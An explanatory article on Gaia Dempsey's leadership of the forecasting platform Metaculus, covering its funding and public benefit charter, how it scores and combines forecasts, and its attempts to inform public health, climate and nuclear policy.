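# Gaia Dempsey on forecasting, collective knowledge and AI governance

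## Gaia Dempsey's career and her leadership of Metaculus

Gaia Dempsey is a technology entrepreneur who co-founded the augmented reality company DAQRI and later became chief executive of Metaculus, a website where people assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. She led Metaculus until April 2024. While there, she argued that public forecasting should work as infrastructure, with a standing system that collects many people's predictions, scores them, and passes the combined result to institutions making decisions.

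### How a forecasting platform works

Metaculus has been building its platform since 2015, according to Dan, who became its chief technology officer in 2022. Everything on the site starts from a question about the future, worded precisely enough that people can later agree on the answer. In *Why Forecasting?*, an introduction for beginners, Metaculus describes its work as offering clearly defined questions on things people care about and letting them check whether their forecasts were accurate.

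*Metaculus Futures* (Dempsey, 2021), a pair of progress reports to a funder, works through a question about how many countries would expand their nuclear arsenals by at least 10% by 2024. The question page gave a starting estimate for each nuclear-armed country, taken from the Federation of American Scientists, a research organization that tracks warheads. China had about 350, so another 35 would meet the threshold. A forecaster had linked to a Washington Post article reporting that China was building more than 100 new missile silos in its western desert. One warhead per silo would exceed the required increase, but a US military analyst in the same article saw a good chance that China was planning a "shell game", hiding a small number of warheads across many silos. A forecaster has to judge whether such a plan would involve at least 35 new warheads, do the same for the other nuclear-armed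 countries, and then estimate how likely each possible total number of countries is.

After the deadline, the question is resolved with a ruling on what happened, based on criteria fixed in advance. In this case the criteria relied on the Federation's figures. That makes the ruling clear, but nobody outside a few governments can count the real warheads, so the question is strictly about what the Federation will estimate. A forecaster with perfect knowledge of China's stockpile could still score badly if the Federation's analysts got it wrong. Many questions worth asking have this problem in some form.

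The arsenal question belonged to the Nuclear Risk Tournament, which Metaculus ran with the think tank Rethink Priorities and which had 27 open questions in its first round. A forecasting tournament is a set of questions on one theme, with rankings and usually prizes for accuracy. (The Federation later worked with Metaculus too, on a tournament about climate tipping points, which FAS's *Prepping for the Climate Tipping Points Tournament* presented as a demonstration for policymakers.) Metaculus also combines the individual answers into an aggregate forecast, one probability or distribution for the whole crowd, which is what an institution would normally read. Dempsey told her funder in March 2021 that the aggregates gave anyone with an internet connection access to "the best current human knowledge about the future". Most of her case for public forecasting relies on some version of this very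 strong claim.

### From augmented reality to Metaculus

Dempsey studied comparative literature, urban design and architecture at New York University, according to me.sh's *Gaia Dempsey*, a third-party profile. She co-founded DAQRI, which worked on augmented reality, a technology that lays digital information over a person's view of the physical world. The Org's *Gaia Dempsey* lists her posts there as vice president of marketing, vice president of business operations, vice president of DAQRI Labs and managing director of DAQRI International. She also founded 7th Future, a consultancy that works with technology leaders on ethical uses of new technologies, and was later an innovation fellow at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture.

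The scientists who founded Metaculus brought her in during 2019, according to the show notes of a 2021 interview with Global Guessing, a podcast about forecasting. In the interview she discussed what her two fields have in common, which the hosts summarize as a focus on "human augmentation as the path forward for technological innovation". That is the hosts' wording and may not reflect her view exactly, but the idea makes sense because both technologies help people decide. A headset adds information to what a worker can see, and a forecasting platform adds other people's judgment to what one person can work out alone.

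Dempsey became chief executive of Metaculus sometime between mid-May 2020 and a 2021 interview in which Global Guessing introduced her by that title. *Prediction Tools Can Save Lives in the COVID-19 Crisis* (Dempsey, 2020) made the case for crowdsourced forecasting of the epidemic, and Scientific American's byline of 13 May listed her as the founder of 7th Future and a consultant to Metaculus. The president of Metaculus's board announced her promotion in an undated post, writing that she had been on the team for more than a year, first as an advisor and then as "prime mover on the pandemic project". The appointment most likely came in the second half of 2020, since by December she was presenting the company's plans to outsiders in the first person plural, though she gave no title.

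Dempsey took over an organization that was already operating, and the board president and the other founders said they would stay centrally involved. Some of what Metaculus did under her will therefore have been their doing as much as hers.

### Looking for someone to pay

Few readers have a reason to pay for accurate public forecasts, because anyone can read them for free. Dempsey's reports from 2020 and 2021 show her trying one solution after another to this problem.

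Her most ambitious plan was a bounty system in which people would attach money to the questions they wanted answered, giving forecasters a reason to work on them. She planned to build it on Web Monetization, a technical standard for small online payments, but her team found that the standard handled only streams of money suited to reading or watching content and could not send a payment to a chosen target. Her fallback plan was to reward people who wrote questions and essays, but she eventually directed the payments into prize pools for tournaments on charitable causes. She said she would have preferred the bounty system.

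Dempsey also tried applying forecasting to finance. In the Trade Signal Tournament, forecasters elected a "Community Trader" who would invest based on their predictions and add the gains to the prize pool. "Will it work? We don't know!" she wrote in June 2021, promising results within three months. During this period Metaculus also ran small pilots in education and took on work for nonprofits and public agencies, including the Virginia Department of Health and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. Dempsey now described Metaculus as both a home for a community of forecasters and a technology and strategy partner for institutions.

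Dempsey put some of her effort into making the site more approachable. She said physicists and quantitative analysts had long been happy there, but people with less background in statistics often told her they found it "intimidating". Her changes included a page view with dark text on a white background, essays with live forecasts embedded in the text, and a major redesign for phones, which accounted for over half the traffic by mid-2021. At the end of June 2021, the redesign was still a few weeks from launch. The number of registered forecasters had already risen from about 12,000 at the start of September 2020 to well over 16,000 six months later. Dempsey attributed the high traffic of 2020 to the year's upheavals, including the pandemic and the US presidential election.

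### The mission, the money and the charter

In the spring of 2022 Dempsey gave the company a wider mission, to build "epistemic infrastructure" with which the global community could "model, understand, predict, and navigate" the most important and complex challenges. She named biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI as the four areas of focus. The new part was the aim of building infrastructure, which is much harder than hosting good predictions because infrastructure has to be there when people need it, and they have to use it.

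At almost the same time, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, recommended a grant of $5.5 million to Metaculus. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* dates the award to May 2022, and Metaculus announced it on 28 July in a post by Dempsey, *Metaculus Awarded $5.5M Grant to Advance Forecasting as a Public Good*. Open Philanthropy's own explanation differed a little from that title. It expected the grant to give "Open Philanthropy, our grantees, and many others" better planning tools, especially for extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens, so it was funding work that it also expected to use.

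Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* records a further $3 million in April 2023, and its *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* records $2.75 million in April 2024, the month Dempsey stepped down. These grants brought the total from one source to $11.25 million in about two years. The money solved, at least for a while, the funding problem that bounties and trading signals had not, but it also made a service for "the global community" depend heavily on a single philanthropic funder with particular interests. Metaculus's focus areas overlap a good deal with the funder's priorities, though the funding did not necessarily shape the agenda, since many of the site's users already shared those concerns. In 2021 Dempsey described a strong contingent of them as effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of effort.

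Metaculus spent first on hiring. In *Metaculus Year in Review 2022*, Dempsey reported that headcount had doubled over the year, without giving an absolute number, and that the company had new teams for leadership, engineering, design and AI forecasting. Some of the engineers would not start until early 2023. The company also recruited over 30 candidates for its Pro Forecasters, a group of people with strong records whom it calls on for selected projects. It rewrote nearly all of its software and launched 13 tournaments with a total of $77,500 in prizes. The prize total was small compared with its $5.5 million grant and suggests that most forecasters were working for something other than money.

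On 12 September 2022 Dempsey announced that the company had become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit US company whose charter commits it to stated public benefits. Metaculus (2022) wrote three commitments into its charter:

- to foster the growth, learning and development of the forecasting and forecasting research communities;
- to support stakeholders who serve the public good, by informing their decisions;
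- to increase public access to information about forecasts of public interest.

She called the change "a formal acknowledgement of our aim to serve the public good", which is about right. Unlike a charity, Metaculus could still have owners and make a profit, and Dan advertised jobs with equity under the new charter.

The form's other requirements depend on the state. In Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the stated benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. This protects a board that turns down a more profitable course for the sake of the mission. But the statute does not set how much weight each interest gets, and it requires the company to report only to shareholders, and only every two years. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce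 the balance, so a forecaster who thought Metaculus had abandoned its public purpose would have no claim under the statute.

The three commitments also set no quantities for "fostering", "supporting" or "increasing", so an active forecasting company would probably do some of each in any year. In 2022 Metaculus built private spaces where an organization could forecast confidentially. This arguably serves the second commitment, since a health department may not want to make its concerns public, while doing nothing for the third.

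Because the terms are so loose, the reporting matters more than the charter. Dempsey promised that the team would report on the commitments every year. Her 2022 letter made a start by listing work under each one: a hackathon and a week of talks for forecasters, tournaments for public health and nuclear policy, joint papers with universities, and forecasts embedded in over 800 news articles. Almost all of this is a count of things produced. For the second commitment, it would be more useful to know how many decisions the forecasts changed, but she gave no example of a partner changing course because of one. In June 2021 she had said the company planned to develop "a rigorous impact assessment framework", but the 2022 letter does not mention one.

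### The handover and later roles

Deger Turan succeeded her as chief executive in April 2024. He had been president of the AI Objectives Institute, where he developed Talk to the City, a platform for communication between under-resourced communities and government officials. Unlike Dempsey, who had learned forecasting on the job, Turan already had commercial experience in it. He had earlier founded Cerebra Technologies, which forecast shifts in public opinion and consumer demand for governments, hedge funds and retailers, according to FAS's *Vehbi Deger Turan*.

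Metaculus's audience kept growing after she left. For its 2025 contest with the investment firm Bridgewater, Metaculus reported over 17,000 competitors, more than ten times the previous year's number and about as many as the whole site had registered users in early 2021.

Dempsey seems to have kept a connection to Metaculus. me.sh lists her as a board member and special advisor there, and as a board member of the *Effective Institutions Project*, which looks for and helps fund ways to improve decision-making at important institutions. The latter role would fit her four years of trying to get institutions to use forecasts. But me.sh is a third-party profile and gives no dates for either board seat, so it is weak evidence that she still holds them.

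## How Metaculus turns many judgments into one forecast

Dempsey described the method most fully in her interview with FAS ahead of the climate tournament. She said forecasters learn from their scores where they went wrong, and so improve. Metaculus gives more weight to people who have been accurate in the past, and when it combines all the forecasts, accurate signals reinforce each other while "errors cancel each other out". She compared this to a neural network, a computer system that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. On Metaculus, the units are people, and scores and prizes act as rewards.

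Dempsey said Metaculus spreads the analyst's job across thousands of people and judges their analysis by its accuracy "rather than the person's position or title". She singled out the trait of "epistemic humility", meaning a readiness to change one's mind when new evidence comes in.

The scoring works much as she described. But Metaculus has since stopped weighting forecasts by track record, and errors cancel only under a condition that forecasters often fail to meet.

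### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability forecast and the outcome, (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster should at least beat that.

Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if honest forecasts get the best average score. The Brier score is proper, but a more obvious rule, scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of rolling a six with a fair die. Under this rule, where higher scores are better, the honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% earns 0.80.

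Metaculus scores its forecasters with another proper rule, based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. This rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if they are right and loses 2.3 if they are wrong. Metaculus also averages each person's score over the time a question is open, so a forecaster who leaves a stale forecast in place keeps losing points, which is probably the closest the rules come to rewarding epistemic humility.

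Dempsey told FAS that forecasters will learn from their score if they have overlooked something. But the score becomes informative only over many questions, which can take years when the events are distant. On one of Metaculus's scales, where a 50% guess earns 0, a forecast of 80% earns +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not. Someone who is right that the probability is 80% will still get −132 one time in five, despite having overlooked nothing. A reckless forecaster who said 99% would get a better score the other four times.

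### Weighting people by track record

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the third has the best record. The combined forecast depends on the method:

| Method | Combined forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.733 | 0.071 | 0.538 |
| Double weight on the third person | 0.775 | 0.051 | 0.601 |
| Median (middle value) | 0.700 | 0.090 | 0.490 |

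Giving the third person's forecast double weight produces a better score than the plain average if the event happens and a worse one if it does not. Over many questions like this one, double weight scores better on average only if such events happen more than about 75.4% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. Using it therefore relies on the third person continuing to be as accurate as before.

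A plain average of forecasts has one advantage that doesn't depend on anyone's skill. If the event happens, the three people's Brier scores average 0.087, while their combined forecast scores 0.071. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.553 and 0.538. The gap is 0.0156 either way, which is the variance of the three forecasts. In any group, the average forecast beats the members' average score by exactly the variance of their forecasts, so some of the "wisdom of the crowd" is just arithmetic. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* puts its combined forecast in the 99.5th percentile of entrants in the 2023 ACX prediction tournament, which is much harder to achieve than beating the average score.

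Metaculus used to publish two aggregate forecasts. It described one, the Community Prediction, as a median that favors recent forecasts. The other, the Metaculus Prediction, weighted forecasters by past performance and then "extremised" the result, pushing it towards 0 or 1 to correct for cognitive biases. Extremising makes sense if people hold different pieces of evidence that point the same way, because the combined evidence is stronger than any one person's share. Dempsey's account to FAS fits the Metaculus Prediction, which Metaculus deprecated in November 2024.

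Only the Community Prediction remains. To calculate it for a yes-or-no question, Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast, numbers them from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest ten get about 43% of the total weight. The Community Prediction is the weighted median, which a few extreme forecasts barely change. By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the person updates or reaffirms it.

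Favoring new forecasts makes sense because old ones may predate important news. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, 2024) extends this idea with a method that estimates when the forecasts last shifted and gives most weight to those made since. The method outperformed standard ones. But on Metaculus, a newcomer who forecast this morning now outweighs a veteran who forecast last month. Metaculus weights forecasts without regard to people's titles, as Dempsey wanted, but also without regard to their accuracy. This weakens her neural network comparison, because the platform no longer adjusts each person's weight based on results, so any learning has to happen in the forecasters themselves.

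Metaculus does not seem to have lost much accuracy. For questions that resolved in 2021, the skill-weighted version had a Brier score of 0.107 and the Community Prediction 0.108. A comment under *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* gives 0.122 and 0.127 for all questions. Simple combinations of forecasts often do as well as weighted ones or better, which forecasting researchers call the "forecast combination puzzle". Past results are a noisy guide to skill, so weights estimated from them add errors of their own.

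*Wisdom of the Crowd vs the Best of the Best*, a study by a Metaculus employee, tested a simpler version of the idea on 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. It ranked users by their reputation before each question opened, then combined the forecasts of only the top 5, 10 or up to 30. The top five did worse than everyone else combined. Groups of 20 or more reliably beat the remaining users, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, and no top group clearly beat the full crowd. Dropping the lowest-ranked users made the combined forecast slightly worse. The skill-weighted version mostly did best, but it also extremised, moving forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, so the weighting may not explain all of its advantage.

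The comparison is a little unfair to the elite groups. A big crowd updates its forecast more often than five people, which helps it on questions that stay open for months. New users also start with a slightly negative reputation, so dropping the "worst" forecasters may have mostly removed beginners. Even so, the results support Dempsey's openness to amateurs better than her emphasis on track records.

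### When errors cancel

Her claim about errors is easy to check with some algebra. Say each of n forecasters has a random error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n]

With 100 forecasters and σ = 0.2, the average has a standard deviation of 0.02 if errors are independent (ρ = 0), a tenth of one person's. At ρ = 0.3 it is about 0.11. Adding more people then hardly helps, because only the first term shrinks as the crowd grows. Even an infinite crowd would stay at about 0.11. The average of those 100 correlated forecasts is about as precise as the average of three independent ones.

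This covers only random error. If everyone forecasts ten percentage points too low, the average will be ten points too low no matter how many forecasters there are. A median does not follow the formula exactly, but it has the same weakness.

Dempsey told FAS that Metaculus combines "statistically independent forecasts". This is not literally true, because users read the same news and each other's comments, and for most of the time a question is open they can see the crowd's current answer before giving their own. To keep early answers from anchoring later ones, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens, and on some tournament questions it has given extra credit for forecasting during that period. Its FAQ says individual biases generally balance out "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way", a condition Dempsey left out.

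Full independence would also deprive forecasters of each other's information and reasoning. Dempsey and her co-authors wrote in their 2020 Scientific American article that sharing these leads to better community predictions, which is plausible. Discussion can shrink individual errors while making them more alike. In a large crowd, the variance of the collective error is roughly σ²ρ, where σ is the typical individual error and ρ is the correlation between errors. If discussion halves σ, the crowd's forecast still improves unless ρ at least quadruples.

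### Forecasting two epidemics

Dempsey wrote that article with Metaculus's two founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin. Its opening closely matches text in *Prediction Resources for the Pandemic* (greg-admin, 2020), posted on the Metaculus site six weeks earlier, so Laughlin probably wrote some of the article. The three wanted to take forecasting out of the hands of "pundits, analysts and the credentialed", though they would still have given extra weight to subject experts. Their main example was a forecast of total COVID-19 infections worldwide, with a median of 622 million, a 25% chance of fewer than 210 million and a 25% chance of more than 1.6 billion.

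The figures almost certainly come from Tamay's (2020) question, *How many infections of SARS-CoV-2 (novel coronavirus)*, which opened on 20 March. It covered all infections later estimated to have occurred before 2021, not only cases confirmed by a test. An older question, Metaculus' *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020), had a range that stopped at 1 billion, too low to show an upper quartile of 1.6 billion. Tamay's question closed to forecasts on 2 November 2020, and Metaculus resolved it on 17 January 2022 at about 1.22 billion.

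The true figure was therefore about twice the median but well inside the middle half of the forecast. A government would have been reasonably prepared if it had planned for the whole range rather than only for 622 million. The forecast was decent for the first months of a pandemic, though a single outcome is weak evidence of calibration.

The median forecast was 620 million when the question closed, almost unchanged since the spring despite months of further evidence. Forecasters then waited more than 14 months to learn that their forecast was half the actual figure, a long time for a system that relies on feedback.

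Forecasters did much better on *How many infections of COVID-19 confirmed by testing will be reported* (isinlor, 2020). Their median was 86 million, and the result was 81.5 million. That question stayed open until mid-November, when much of the year's count was already public. Total infections were harder to forecast because nobody could observe them directly, and forecasters probably relied on the same incomplete data.

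*Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) shows shared error more clearly. The research team, which included Dempsey, collected 1,275 forecasts from 442 Metaculus users on six questions about the 2022 outbreak. Three questions were about the number of cases in Europe, the United States and Canada, two were about how many countries and US states would report cases, and one was about whether the World Health Organization would declare an international emergency. The team combined the forecasts with equal weights, so the study does not test the skill weighting that Dempsey described to FAS.

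Individuals tended to underestimate the outbreak on every numerical question, at almost every point before the deadline. The researchers also found that the value each person considered most likely tracked the latest reported figure. In a growing outbreak that figure is close to the lowest possible answer, so hundreds of people started from the same number and erred in the same direction.

Yet the combined forecast was more accurate than three simple models when the deadline was two to eight weeks away. One was a random walk, which assumes no trend from the last reported number. Another assumed a linear trend, and the third assumed exponential growth. At one week the random walk was more accurate than the combined forecast, since a case count usually changes little in a week. Forecasts that share a bias can still be more accurate than the alternatives, but these alternatives were weak. The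 researchers chose them as baselines, not as serious attempts to predict mpox.

The website's design may also have helped by accident. On some questions, users entered their forecasts on a logarithmic scale, which gave very large numbers more probability than they may have intended. This improved the scores because the outbreak was bigger than most people expected. Metaculus also did not let users give any value a probability of zero, even when they knew it was impossible. A week before the deadline, Canada had already reported 260 cases, but the combined forecast still put a 10% chance on a final total below 38.

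The researchers left the emergency question out of the model comparison because none of the models could forecast it. The crowd's median forecast was 39% three weeks before the declaration and 40% one week before. Because the emergency was declared, the 40% forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 a forecast of 50% would have received.

Two smaller findings are relevant to Dempsey's ideas about who forecasts well. Users typically made their last forecast only about a week after their first, so many had stopped updating while the outbreak was still growing. The team also emailed experts in infectious disease modeling to ask for predictions, but only one said they had taken part. The study therefore cannot show whether the crowd would have forecast better than such experts.

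Thomas McAndrew, who led the mpox study, later compared equal weights with performance weights on flu forecasts, in an abstract that christian shared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Metaculus users predicted the size and timing of the 2023–24 peak in hospitalizations for ten US states. The performance-weighted forecast tended to be more accurate, which is some of the better evidence for Dempsey's original method. Its uncertainty also shrank around the peak, unlike that of the equally weighted forecast. But both forecasts underestimated the peak at the start of the season, so giving more weight to the better forecasters did not remove this shared error.

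## How forecasts are meant to inform public decisions

Dempsey argues for using forecasts in government because preventing a disaster requires comparing how the world would look with and without some intervention. Conditional forecasts can supply that comparison, since each one predicts an outcome assuming that another event does or does not happen. Dempsey concludes that institutions with this comparison will make better choices.

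### Preparing for an event and preventing it

The 2020 Scientific American article that Dempsey wrote with Metaculus's founders discusses comparing the world with an intervention to the world without it. Its examples are the Y2K bug, which programmers fixed before computer clocks rolled over to 2000, and the hole in the ozone layer, which shrank after countries restricted the chemicals responsible. Nobody sees the disaster that a successful intervention prevented, so people can easily conclude afterwards that there was never any danger. Predicting an intervention's effect is even harder than judging it afterwards, and people still argue about Y2K, partly because some countries that spent little on it also had few problems.

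The article's own COVID-19 forecast estimated infections given whatever governments ended up doing. A health ministry could use it to decide how many masks to buy, but not to work out whether closing schools would reduce infections. An ordinary forecast is enough for many decisions like the one about masks.

In her interview with FAS, Dempsey said that conditional forecasts "give you the delta" between taking an action and not taking it. She wanted to ask only about policies that might realistically be adopted. Metaculus could estimate how outlawing all cars tomorrow would affect emissions, for example, but the answer wouldn't be very useful. She promised that the method would make the relative expected value of different policies "unmistakably clear".

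### The Climate Tipping Points Tournament

Metaculus launched its first large test of the method, on zero-emission vehicles (mostly electric cars), with the Federation of American Scientists on 27 January 2023 (Metaculus, 2023). Dempsey said it was for "policy entrepreneurs who need empirically grounded analysis". The Federation hoped to find "positive tipping points", levels of adoption beyond which falling prices and more chargers keep sales growing without further help.

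According to Metaculus' *Climate Tipping Points* (2023), the first round had about 14 groups of questions on factors that affect the adoption of zero-emission vehicles, and most groups covered several years between 2023 and 2035. The second round opened in March and added the conditional questions. These would "quantify the impacts of specific policies or events coming to pass", christian (2023) wrote in *Metaculus's Climate Tipping Points Tournament Enters Round 2*.

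Several of these conditional questions were about the percentage of light vehicles sold in the United States in 2030 that would be zero-emission vehicles (ZEVs). In Metaculus' *Conditional on the number of states adopting ZEV mandates* (2023), the median forecasts were 50.1% and 29.3%, with the higher figure presumably for the case where more states require carmakers to sell ZEVs. The gap was about half as large in *Conditional on the number of public charging stations* (2023), at 52.6% and 41.5%. *Conditional on gas prices, what will be the percent of light vehicles* had forecasts of 41.4% if gas costs more than $3.30 and 31.1% if it doesn't. Metal prices, which affect the cost of batteries, made little difference to the forecasts, with medians of 34.3% and 36.5% in *Conditional on the change in the transition metal index* (2023).

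These are thin results. The mandate question had only 10 forecasters and no comments when it showed those medians, even though half of the tournament's $5,000 in prizes was for comments on this round. The other half was for accuracy, but only on questions that resolve before March 2027. The 2030 sales questions resolve in 2031, so nobody could win money by getting these conditional forecasts right.

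Some of the policies were also unlikely to pass. In RyanBeck's question *Will a new federal "Cash for Clunkers" program be passed into law*, forecasters gave a 6% chance that such a program, which would pay people to trade in old cars, would become law before 2027. Metaculus scores a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, so if the 6% was about right, there was about a 94% chance that nobody would ever learn how good the "if it passes" forecast was.

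No policymaker seems to have left a public record of using the results. The Federation's own 2023 policy memo on the subject, *Leveraging Positive Tipping Points to Accelerate Decarbonization*, recommended ZEV mandates and urged the Environmental Protection Agency to finalize strict emissions standards for cars. Its author thanked Erica Goldman, the Federation's science policy director, who had promoted the tournament at its launch. The memo does not mention the tournament, though the wide gap on the mandate question appears to support its recommendation.

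### When the gap is not the effect

It was probably better to leave the 21-point gap out of the memo, because it doesn't measure the effect of mandates. States are more likely to adopt mandates where electric cars are already popular, and political conditions that favor mandates probably favor other climate policies too. A good forecaster accounts for this, so the two forecasts would differ even if mandates had no effect. Statisticians call it confounding when a third factor affects both the policy and the outcome.

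Suppose that favorable and unfavorable political climates are equally likely. In a favorable one, a policy passes 80% of the time and the desired outcome follows 70% of the time. In an unfavorable one, the figures are 20% and 30%. The policy itself has no effect. Out of 1,000 such situations, we would expect:

| Political climate | Policy passes | Outcome follows | Policy does not pass | Outcome follows |
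|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable (500) | 400 | 280 | 100 | 70 |
| Unfavorable (500) | 100 | 30 | 400 | 120 |
| Total | 500 | 310 (62%) | 500 | 190 (38%) |

An ideal forecaster would give the outcome a 62% chance if the policy passes and a 38% chance if it does not, a "delta" of 24 points even though the policy has no effect. If the policy instead reduced the chance of the outcome by 10 points in both climates, the forecasts would be 52% and 38%, and the harmful policy would still look helpful.

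Better forecasters would not fix this, because 62% and 38% are the right answers to the question. Someone who understood that the policy does nothing and so answered 50% both times would get a worse average Brier score (0.25 instead of 0.236). Confounding can also make a good policy look bad, since governments often act because things are getting worse.

Metaculus knew about the problem, and its rules for the comment prize promised higher ratings for estimates of "the impact of confounding and/or reverse causality". But this leaves the correction in the comments, which a busy official may never read, and the mandate question had no comments.

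*Simulating Trump EV Policy Change Impacts* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, instead changes one policy at a time in a simulation. The 2025 law that ended federal tax credits for electric cars lowered their projected share of new vehicles in 2030 from 48.0% to 39.4%. Revoking the federal waiver that lets California set its own vehicle standards, which other states can copy, made little difference if other policies stayed in place but a significant difference if they did not. So even without confounding, a policy may not have a single effect that a forecast could identify. A simulation is also limited by its assumptions about how buyers and carmakers behave.

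### Ways around confounding

The cleanest remedy is to decide by lottery. If a coin flip determined whether the policy in the example passed, both forecasts would be 50% and the gap between them would correctly be zero. A health department could use a lottery to choose which counties get a vaccination campaign, but Congress will not pass laws this way.

Another option is to include the confounder in the question. If the question specifies a favorable climate, the right forecast is 70% with or without the policy. But the question writer has to know the confounders, and each added condition makes it less likely that the conditions will all be met and the forecast can be scored.

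Metaculus returned to the problem after Dempsey left. When the company rewrote its site, Sylvain Chevalier wrote about its plans and said the challenge was to find conditional questions without confounding. It was not yet clear, he said, whether these could be flexible enough to be useful. One of his ideas was to forecast many long-term outcomes of a single yes-or-no decision, such as the UK's GDP in 2030 if it votes to leave the European Union. That example is better than most because the outcome of a close referendum is not too far from random. He also thought policies backed by credible commitments would be less confounded than later interventions.

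Chevalier's most radical suggestion was to ask forecasters directly how much a policy would change an outcome. This avoids confounding, but nobody can score the answers, because the outcome can't be observed both with and without the policy. He accepted that and thought a crowd's answer would still be worth having. This is a big concession, because Dempsey had told FAS that predictive accuracy was the "gold standard" for trusting an explanation, and the credibility of these answers would have to come from the forecasters' records on other questions.

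Chevalier also imagined contests to find interventions whose two conditional forecasts differ widely. The useless policy above has a 24-point gap, so it would do well in such a contest unless the judges screened for confounding.

Forecasts can also supply inputs to a causal model instead of replacing it. Molly Hickman of Metaculus discusses this approach in a 2025 essay, *Conditional Forecasting As Model Parameterization*, and Metaculus had earlier explored something similar with Virginia's health department and modelers at the University of Virginia. People would forecast the uncertain inputs, such as how well vaccines work against a new variant, and the model would calculate the effects of different policies. This is probably the most practical remedy for a government that already has modelers.

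### What reached officials in Virginia

Metaculus's closest work with a government was Keep Virginia Safe, a tournament it launched with the state's health department in April 2021. 224 people made 14,937 forecasts on 86 questions about the pandemic. The department's COVID-19 teams first described what they were unsure about. Metaculus then suggested dozens of questions, and officials ranked and edited them and added their own.

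Staff presented the forecasts at planning meetings and on statewide calls with local health workers, and shared them with the governor at least once. The forecasts were fairly accurate. The final median was within 10% of the result on 19 of 30 numerical questions, and 21 of 43 results fell within the middle half of the forecast, about what good calibration requires. But none of the events in the 13 resolved date questions happened later than forecasters expected, so officials who planned around those dates would have tended to be late.

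The best example of a forecast filling a real gap is about travel nurses' pay. The department tracked hospital beds and the university modeled their use, but officials had little information on staffing as the Omicron wave approached. Metaculus supplied forecasts of what travel nurses would earn in Virginia and reported that these contributed to "key decisions on hospital and workforce flexibility". It did not name the decisions or explain what officials would have done without the forecasts, and it conceded that few of the tournament's questions "were linked directly to policy decisions".

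The Virginia Department of Health's own account, *Foresight & Analytics*, is similar. It credits the university's models with the decision to pause alternative care facilities early in the pandemic, which saved substantial resources. It says Metaculus improved the department's foresight, but mentions no particular decision.

Venkatramanan, Cambeiro and colleagues (2022), including Dempsey, studied a related tournament during the first Omicron wave. The crowd predicted cases about as well as the combined models that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected, though both underestimated the surge. The forecasters may have been most useful in challenging an official estimate. On 20 December 2021 the CDC estimated that Omicron had made up 73.2% of US infections in the previous week. Many forecasters called this implausible given how fast the variant was growing, and the CDC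 later revised the figure to 22.5%. An official who read those objections would have been better informed than one who relied on the CDC's original estimate, but the researchers do not report that any official acted on them.

Metaculus made linking forecasts to decisions a main goal of its next tournament with the department, which began in January 2023. Two months in, Metaculus' *Keep Virginia Safe II Update* (2023) listed ways the forecasts were already helping. For example, forecasters thought a second flu peak was unlikely, so officials "can allocate those resources more effectively". Metaculus did not report that officials had moved any resources. By the end of September 2023, officials had stopped consulting the forecasts. Metaculus gave no reason, and the tournament continued without the officials until April 2024.

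### Nuclear risk and powerful institutions

Metaculus turned to its Pro Forecasters for the war in Ukraine. Pros need scores in the top 2% of users, at least a year's experience and a history of explaining their forecasts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*. Schoenegger, one of the first Pros, said public tournaments create a tension between helping other forecasters and beating them, whereas Metaculus gives Pros an incentive to share their reasoning. He said that after 18 months of good results, "we don't know yet" whether he would do better than average over the next 40 years.

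Thirteen Pros forecast nuclear risks for 2022 in a private project and met twice to discuss them. *Russia Ukraine Conflict Forecasting Nuclear Risk in 2022* (Bosse and Phillips, 2022) reports their median forecasts as of 24 March: 0.35% for a full-scale nuclear exchange between Russia and the United States, 2% for a Russian detonation that killed someone outside Russia, 11% for a Russian nuclear test and 35% for Russia placing nuclear weapons in Belarus. None of these happened that year. This is weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate, because the Pros thought each event unlikely, and one year without a nuclear exchange can't distinguish a 0.35% risk from one ten times as high.

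A government deciding whether to send Ukraine longer-range weapons would want to know how much the shipment would raise the risk. These forecasts gave only the overall level of risk. Metaculus tried to address this with Red Lines in Ukraine, a project with the nuclear security expert Peter Scoblic that asked how likely nuclear use would be if particular events occurred. In *Announcing Metaculus’s ‘Red Lines in Ukraine’ Forecasting Project*, christian (2022) hoped these conditional forecasts would "provide guidance for action".

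Confounding is especially dangerous here. Western governments are more likely to take a risky step when their intelligence suggests that Russia will not respond. The forecast of nuclear use given that step should therefore be fairly low, but a government without that intelligence would be wrong to be reassured by it. Metaculus does not seem to have named a decision that either project influenced, though a defense ministry would be unlikely to disclose one.

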